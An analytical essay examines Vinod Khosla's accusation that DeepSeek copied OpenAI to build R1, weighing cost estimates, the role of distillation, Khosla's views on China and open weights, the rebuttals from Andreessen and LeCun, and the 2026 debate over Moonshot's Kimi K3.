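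Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis published the largest estimate on 31 January 2025, putting DeepSeek's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion, plus another $944 million to operate them. David Sacks cited the report that day as showing that DeepSeek had spent over $1 billion on its cluster, according to FOX Business' *Trump's AI czar flags report questioning DeepSeek's cost of developing AI models*.

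The $1.6 billion figure is an estimate of what the hardware cost, not the price of R1. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, and the two companies used them for trading, serving customers, research and training. The chips would also be used to train later models. Princeton CITP's *It Wasn’t Me* nevertheless describes $1.6 billion as DeepSeek's possible "total cost to get to R1". That overstates R1's cost, while the headlines about $6 million understated it.

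### How unusual the cost was

Much of the shock in January 2025 came from comparing the cost of one DeepSeek training run with American companies' total spending. Amodei wrote that training Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a fairer comparison, had cost "a few $10M's", so DeepSeek had not done for $6 million what cost American companies billions.

Amodei estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 9 to 12 months before DeepSeek trained V3, so by then a model as good as Sonnet should have cost a third or a quarter as much. He also thought V3 was worse than Sonnet, by enough to halve the expected cost again, so about an eighth of Sonnet's cost would have been normal. If Sonnet cost $30 million, for example, V3 would have been expected to cost about $3.8 million, which is less than DeepSeek reported.

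Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for tighter export controls, so he had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement. The factor of two is also his own judgement. But he accepted the $6 million figure at face value. Hassabis, another competitor, said that DeepSeek was "not an outlier on the efficiency curve", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that its cost was impossibly low. A researcher at a leading American AI company similarly told The Obsolete Newsletter that the results were within the range expected from ordinary improvements in algorithms.

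### What distillation could have saved

Distillation from ChatGPT would not make the reported GPU-hours false, because the computing needed for pre-training depends on the number of active parameters and tokens, not on where the text came from.

Copying OpenAI would not have saved much on R1's final training either. Epoch AI estimated that R1's roughly 800,000 fine-tuning examples might come to 6.4 billion tokens. At o1's list price, that much output would have cost about $384,000, much of it for reasoning that OpenAI kept hidden. That is more than the reported cost of all R1's added training. DeepSeek says it made its own examples with $10,000 worth of computing.

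The larger savings would have been in research. A company with access to a stronger model can use its answers as training data instead of paying people to write them, and can skip some experiments because it has a working example to aim at. The $5.6 million excludes these costs anyway. Baker thought DeepSeek probably could not have trained R1 without access to GPT-4o or o1. If he was right, OpenAI had in effect paid for some of DeepSeek's research, and the reported cost could still be accurate.

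There is little evidence of how much a follower saves this way. Denain and Wu expected companies that learn from the leaders to need fewer experiments and so spend a larger share of their research computing on final training runs. MiniMax, which Anthropic accuses of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude, fits that pattern, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. A follower can also save on experiments without distilling anything, by reading published research or by knowing that a method works, as DeepSeek did after OpenAI released o1.

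## How the claim fits Khosla's view of China, and how others answered

Khosla had been warning about Chinese AI for almost two years before he posted about R1. In spring 2023 he spoke to Bloomberg News of a "techno-economic war" with China that would last two decades, according to the Stars and Stripes version of the interview. He argued that whichever country dominated AI would gain enormous influence abroad, and he wanted democracy and free speech to win. He thought China had an advantage because it could "take many more risks, make many more errors". He saw China as a capable rival, and in the published remarks he did not predict that it would catch up by copying.

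He also refused to invest in China or raise money there. "We'll never be in China," he said, citing Beijing's preference for Chinese start-ups and values he did not share. The refusal may well have cost him money, since Sequoia China, an affiliate of the American firm Sequoia Capital, had done very well from investing in companies such as ByteDance, which owns TikTok.

Robison (2023), in *Legendary Silicon Valley investor Vinod Khosla says the existential risk*, reports that in December 2023 Khosla thought sentient AI, a danger that worries many AI researchers, was about as likely as an asteroid to kill everyone. He considered the risk from China "orders of magnitude" higher. One of his examples was a Chinese campaign that used AI to aim thousands of bots at individual voters.

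### The case against open weights

Because of this view, Khosla argued that American companies should not release the weights of their most advanced models. He defended this position publicly in March 2024, after Elon Musk sued OpenAI, partly for no longer making its work open. Khosla took OpenAI's side, and Marc Andreessen accused him of "lobbying to ban open source". Khosla replied, "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?", the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs, and added that AI was "more serious for national security". *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker* (Confino, 2024) reproduces the exchange.

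Andreessen rejected the analogy, saying "AI isn't nukes, it's math." He also took it literally, pointing out that the Manhattan Project had armed guards and strict vetting, whereas he thought a spy could get into an American AI company by bribing the cleaners to plug in USB sticks. He said he assumed China was already downloading the companies' research every night. He was mocking the idea of treating AI as a state secret, and Fortune (2024) reports that he meant to call out people like Khosla as "AI authoritarians". But his point about security is fair even if the nightly downloads were rhetorical, because withholding weights does little good if a rival can steal them. Khosla agreed that the government should help protect the most advanced models and require companies to accept that help.

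He also confirmed the lobbying in December 2024, when he told James Joaquin, a fellow investor, that he was "a huge China hawk" and had long pressed for a ban on open-sourcing state-of-the-art models. *If You Want Something, Try To Make It Happen* (Joaquin, 2024) quotes him as saying that he had taken his arguments to the CIA, a national security adviser and many senators. He called the position unusual for him because he generally supports open source.

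The proposed ban was narrower than Andreessen suggested. In October 2024 Khosla told Albergotti (2024), in *Vinod Khosla on OpenAI, national security and AI's climate impact*, that it should cover "only state-of-the-art models". Companies could still release older or weaker ones. Two months later he went further and included research, telling Joaquin that the Chinese did good research and that he would prefer "if they published their research and we didn't".

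### How well a copied R1 fits

If DeepSeek copied OpenAI to make R1, that would fit Khosla's view of the race, with America still inventing and China catching up by taking what America invents. It would be harder for him to explain if DeepSeek had developed R1 independently. OpenAI had previewed o1 only in September 2024 and had kept its training methods secret, so in that case secrecy would have protected its lead for about four months.

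But if R1 was a copy, that does not support the policy Khosla drew from this view, which was to keep model weights closed. Distillation doesn't need the weights, and OpenAI never released o1's. If DeepSeek distilled o1, it did so despite the restriction Khosla wanted. Defences that could work against distillation include checking who customers are, limiting bulk requests and hiding the chain of thought.

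Khosla knew about the last of these. He told Albergotti that OpenAI's new reasoning model would not show how it reached a conclusion, because the explanation might contain "hints about the technology". He said some models "can be reverse engineered" and others can't. So he had been thinking about copying through outputs more than three months before he accused DeepSeek of it. That makes the accusation look less like an excuse he invented when Nvidia's shares fell. But it also means he was primed to see copying when a Chinese reasoning model appeared, and he never documented his impression, which are reasons for caution.

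R1 was also an open Chinese release, while o1 was closed. A month earlier, Khosla had said he would prefer this arrangement. He could consistently welcome the publication and object to the copying, but the surviving sentence from his post contains only the objection.

Khosla's worry about American openness finds some support in a remark by Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, although LeCun strongly advocated open models. In January 2025 he wrote that DeepSeek had profited from open research and open-source work. He cited PyTorch, a software toolkit for building AI models, and the Llama language models, both of which came from Meta and were free to use. DeepSeek had also released two Llama models that it had trained on R1's outputs.

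Khosla's ban would have stopped very little of this. PyTorch is a programming tool, and the Llama models that DeepSeek retrained were well short of the state of the art. If Americans had stopped publishing research, which was his broader wish, DeepSeek would have lost access to more. But American developers would also have lost access to one another's work, which they rely on at least as much as DeepSeek does.

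### Other readings of R1

LeCun argued the opposite of Khosla, though he too noted that DeepSeek had built on other people's work. He wrote that R1 showed open models overtaking proprietary ones, and that people who thought it showed China overtaking the United States were misreading it. In his account, DeepSeek had added new ideas of its own and published the results, so others could now build on them too. Goldman (2025), in *DeepSeek just flipped the AI script in favor of open-source*, called the irony for OpenAI and Anthropic "brutal".

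"Overtaking" was too strong a word, since R1 roughly matched o1 and OpenAI had already previewed a better model, o3, in December 2024. LeCun's point about how the work spreads was better supported. Anyone could examine R1, run it and train on its outputs, and developers soon did.

Andreessen was even more enthusiastic. In a post on X on 24 January, he called R1 one of the most impressive breakthroughs he had ever seen and, as open source, "a profound gift to the world". Two days later he compared it to Sputnik, which sounds more like a warning. The two remarks are compatible if he thought Americans should both use R1 and respond to the competition.

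Andreessen and LeCun both wrote before Khosla's post, so neither was answering it. Andreessen had answered Khosla by name in March 2024, in an argument over open-source AI. LeCun joined that argument, complaining of people who lobby against open-source AI and "invoke military and economic security". This closely describes Khosla's position, though LeCun did not name him.

LeCun worked for Meta, which had invested heavily in Llama, and Andreessen sat on its board. Readers who are wary of Khosla's opinion of R1 because of his stake in OpenAI have a similar reason to be wary of theirs.

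### The charge of hypocrisy

The best-known reply to the copying accusation was that OpenAI had no right to complain, because it had trained its own models on other people's work without asking. The technology site 404 Media described OpenAI in a headline as "furious" that DeepSeek might have stolen "all the data OpenAI stole from us". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of OpenAI, made the same objection. The Los Angeles Times compared OpenAI's complaint with those that authors had been making against OpenAI.

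These critics were answering the wider accusation and were mainly criticizing OpenAI. Their objection applies to Khosla only because he used the phrase "ripped off" on behalf of a company he partly owned. It counts against the moral judgement in that phrase, but not against the claim that DeepSeek distilled o1, since a company that took other people's writing can still have its own product copied.

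OpenAI argues that training on publicly available text is fair use under American copyright law, while its terms of use forbid customers to build competing models from its outputs. On this view, DeepSeek would have broken an agreement, whereas OpenAI had none with the authors whose text it used. That may matter in court, but I doubt it would persuade many authors, because they never had the chance to set terms. A reader who thinks it is acceptable to learn from published text will find it hard to condemn distillation as theft, but could still call it a breach of contract.

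### The objection that he had money at stake

Khosla had made a large early investment in OpenAI, so R1 threatened his wealth as well as his view of the world. He can't easily call it unfair to suggest that this interest may have influenced his claim, because he has made the same kind of objection to others. In the 2023 interview he said he "80%" suspected that Musk had called for a pause in AI development to catch up. He also said that Apple had "too much business in China to offend the Chinese".

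Khosla's stake in OpenAI does not show that he was insincere. His hostility to Chinese technology was on record long before R1, and he had acted on it by staying out of a profitable market. But he invested in OpenAI in 2019, before he made any of the statements described here, and a ban on open frontier models would have hurt Meta far more than OpenAI. His beliefs and his financial interests nearly always favored the same positions, so we cannot tell from his statements about AI and China which motivated him.

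### Khosla on China in 2026

Khosla had not softened his view by March 2026, when he told Fortune's editor-in-chief, "We are in a techno-economic war with China," and added that people shouldn't call it anything else. He said that whoever won the AI race would win economic power and influence in Southeast Asia, Latin America and Europe. Gordon (2026), in *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla, a vocal Trump critic, agrees with the president*, notes that AI was a rare point of agreement between Khosla and the administration.

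Khosla was less sure about the politics. In Fortune's transcript, *Billionaire OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla predicts how awesome life could be* (2026), he said he preferred democracy but "couldn't argue" that China's system was bad, adding, "Maybe I'm too brainwashed."

Later that month he spoke, mostly about American politics, at the Hill & Valley Forum, which brings together technology executives and Washington policymakers. He called politics "the single biggest danger to AI adoption" and predicted that fear of AI would be the biggest issue in the 2028 presidential election, according to *Billionaire OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla thinks 80% of jobs could vanish* (Munis, 2026). His fellow panellist, Senator Maria Cantwell, raised the question of foreign technology. She proposed a "tech NATO" of democracies that would agree on common principles and avoid buying from countries that build back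 doors into their products.

Khosla suggested that the United States could develop a free AI doctor for everyone in the world. This would be a direct way to win the influence he cares about, and it is fairly close to what Chinese developers do when they give away their models. Gordon mentions that Airbnb's customer-service chatbot runs on Alibaba's Qwen. If the war is over whose technology the world uses, a free model that is nearly as good as the best may do more to win it than a better one that people have to pay for, and an American ban on open frontier models would leave more of that market to China. Khosla could reply that his ban allows American companies to release models slightly behind the frontier, as OpenAI did in August 2025.

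### His response to Kimi K3

In July 2026 another Chinese release, Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3, gave Khosla an occasion to repeat his accusation. It became the first Chinese model to top Frontend Code Arena, which ranks models on coding. David Sacks called this "concerning" and used it to argue for lighter regulation of American companies, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

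Khosla agreed with Sacks but also blamed American immigration policy, which he wrote was "scaring away brilliant talent" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows*). The reports of his response do not mention copying.

Khosla had already argued for easier immigration in 2023, when he told Bloomberg that "we should print a visa" for anyone who finished a PhD in the United States. In July 2025 he called immigration policy the biggest threat to American competitiveness in AI, ahead of electricity shortages at data centres, and said that "talent drives everything", according to GeekWire.

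American immigration policy may well drive people away, but it does not seem to have driven away Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, who took his PhD at Carnegie Mellon University and then built his company in China. He graduated in 2019, so the immigration measures of 2025 and 2026 cannot explain his choice. His former adviser, Ruslan Salakhutdinov, remembers him as "quite determined to go back and build a start-up". Salakhutdinov told The National (2026) that the American immigration process can be intimidating even for star graduates, but that many of his foreign PhD students stay.

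K3 threatened OpenAI's business just as R1 had, and an investor who cared only about protecting his stake could have called it another copy. Khosla instead described it as the work of talented people whom America should have kept. This is slight evidence against the view that he alleges theft whenever a Chinese model does well. His explanation also makes his certainty about R1 harder to justify, since a country with that much talent might have produced R1 without much help. But he may have had no shared mistakes to point to this time, and OpenAI's detailed distillation complaint, which concerned Moonshot, came only at the end of September.

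Sacks moved in the same direction. In January 2025 he accused DeepSeek of distilling OpenAI's models (Nolan, 2025, *DeepSeek used OpenAI's model to train its competitor using 'distillation'*). After K3, according to Fortune (2026), he complained on social media about American companies' "woke lobotomized models" and singled out Anthropic for making the country less competitive.

### Where the argument stands

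Even Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said distillation alone could not explain the Chinese model Kimi K3, according to Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3*. Ball thought Chinese companies gave their models away to win users, because few people would pay for Chinese models that trailed the best. Marcus asked what $1 trillion of American spending on AI had bought when China had spent so much less, and he wanted Congress to investigate.

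By late July, some people in the industry were debating whether the United States should ban Chinese open models, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026). Khosla had proposed restricting what American companies release, whereas these bans would restrict what Americans use. They would be hard to enforce against individuals, who can copy downloaded weights like any other file, but the government could impose them on its contractors and on large cloud companies. American businesses would then lose access to cheap models that their foreign competitors could still run.

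Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, defended the open Chinese models. He has an obvious interest in doing so, since Nvidia can sell chips to anyone who runs an open model, whoever made it. Salakhutdinov answered the Manhattan Project comparison with a joke. Some people were now describing a world dominated by open models as "full AI communism", which he said felt much safer than the earlier comparison of open weights to nuclear weapons.

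Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, suggested that American labs should distill too. This would be technically easy with open Chinese models, because a developer with the weights can generate as many answers as its computing power allows, and no API provider can cut it off. DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly permits it. Smaller American developers would gain the most, since a company that already has the best model would learn less from a weaker one. Tan also treats distillation as an ordinary way to compete, which is hard to reconcile with Khosla calling it a rip-off, if distillation is what Khosla meant.
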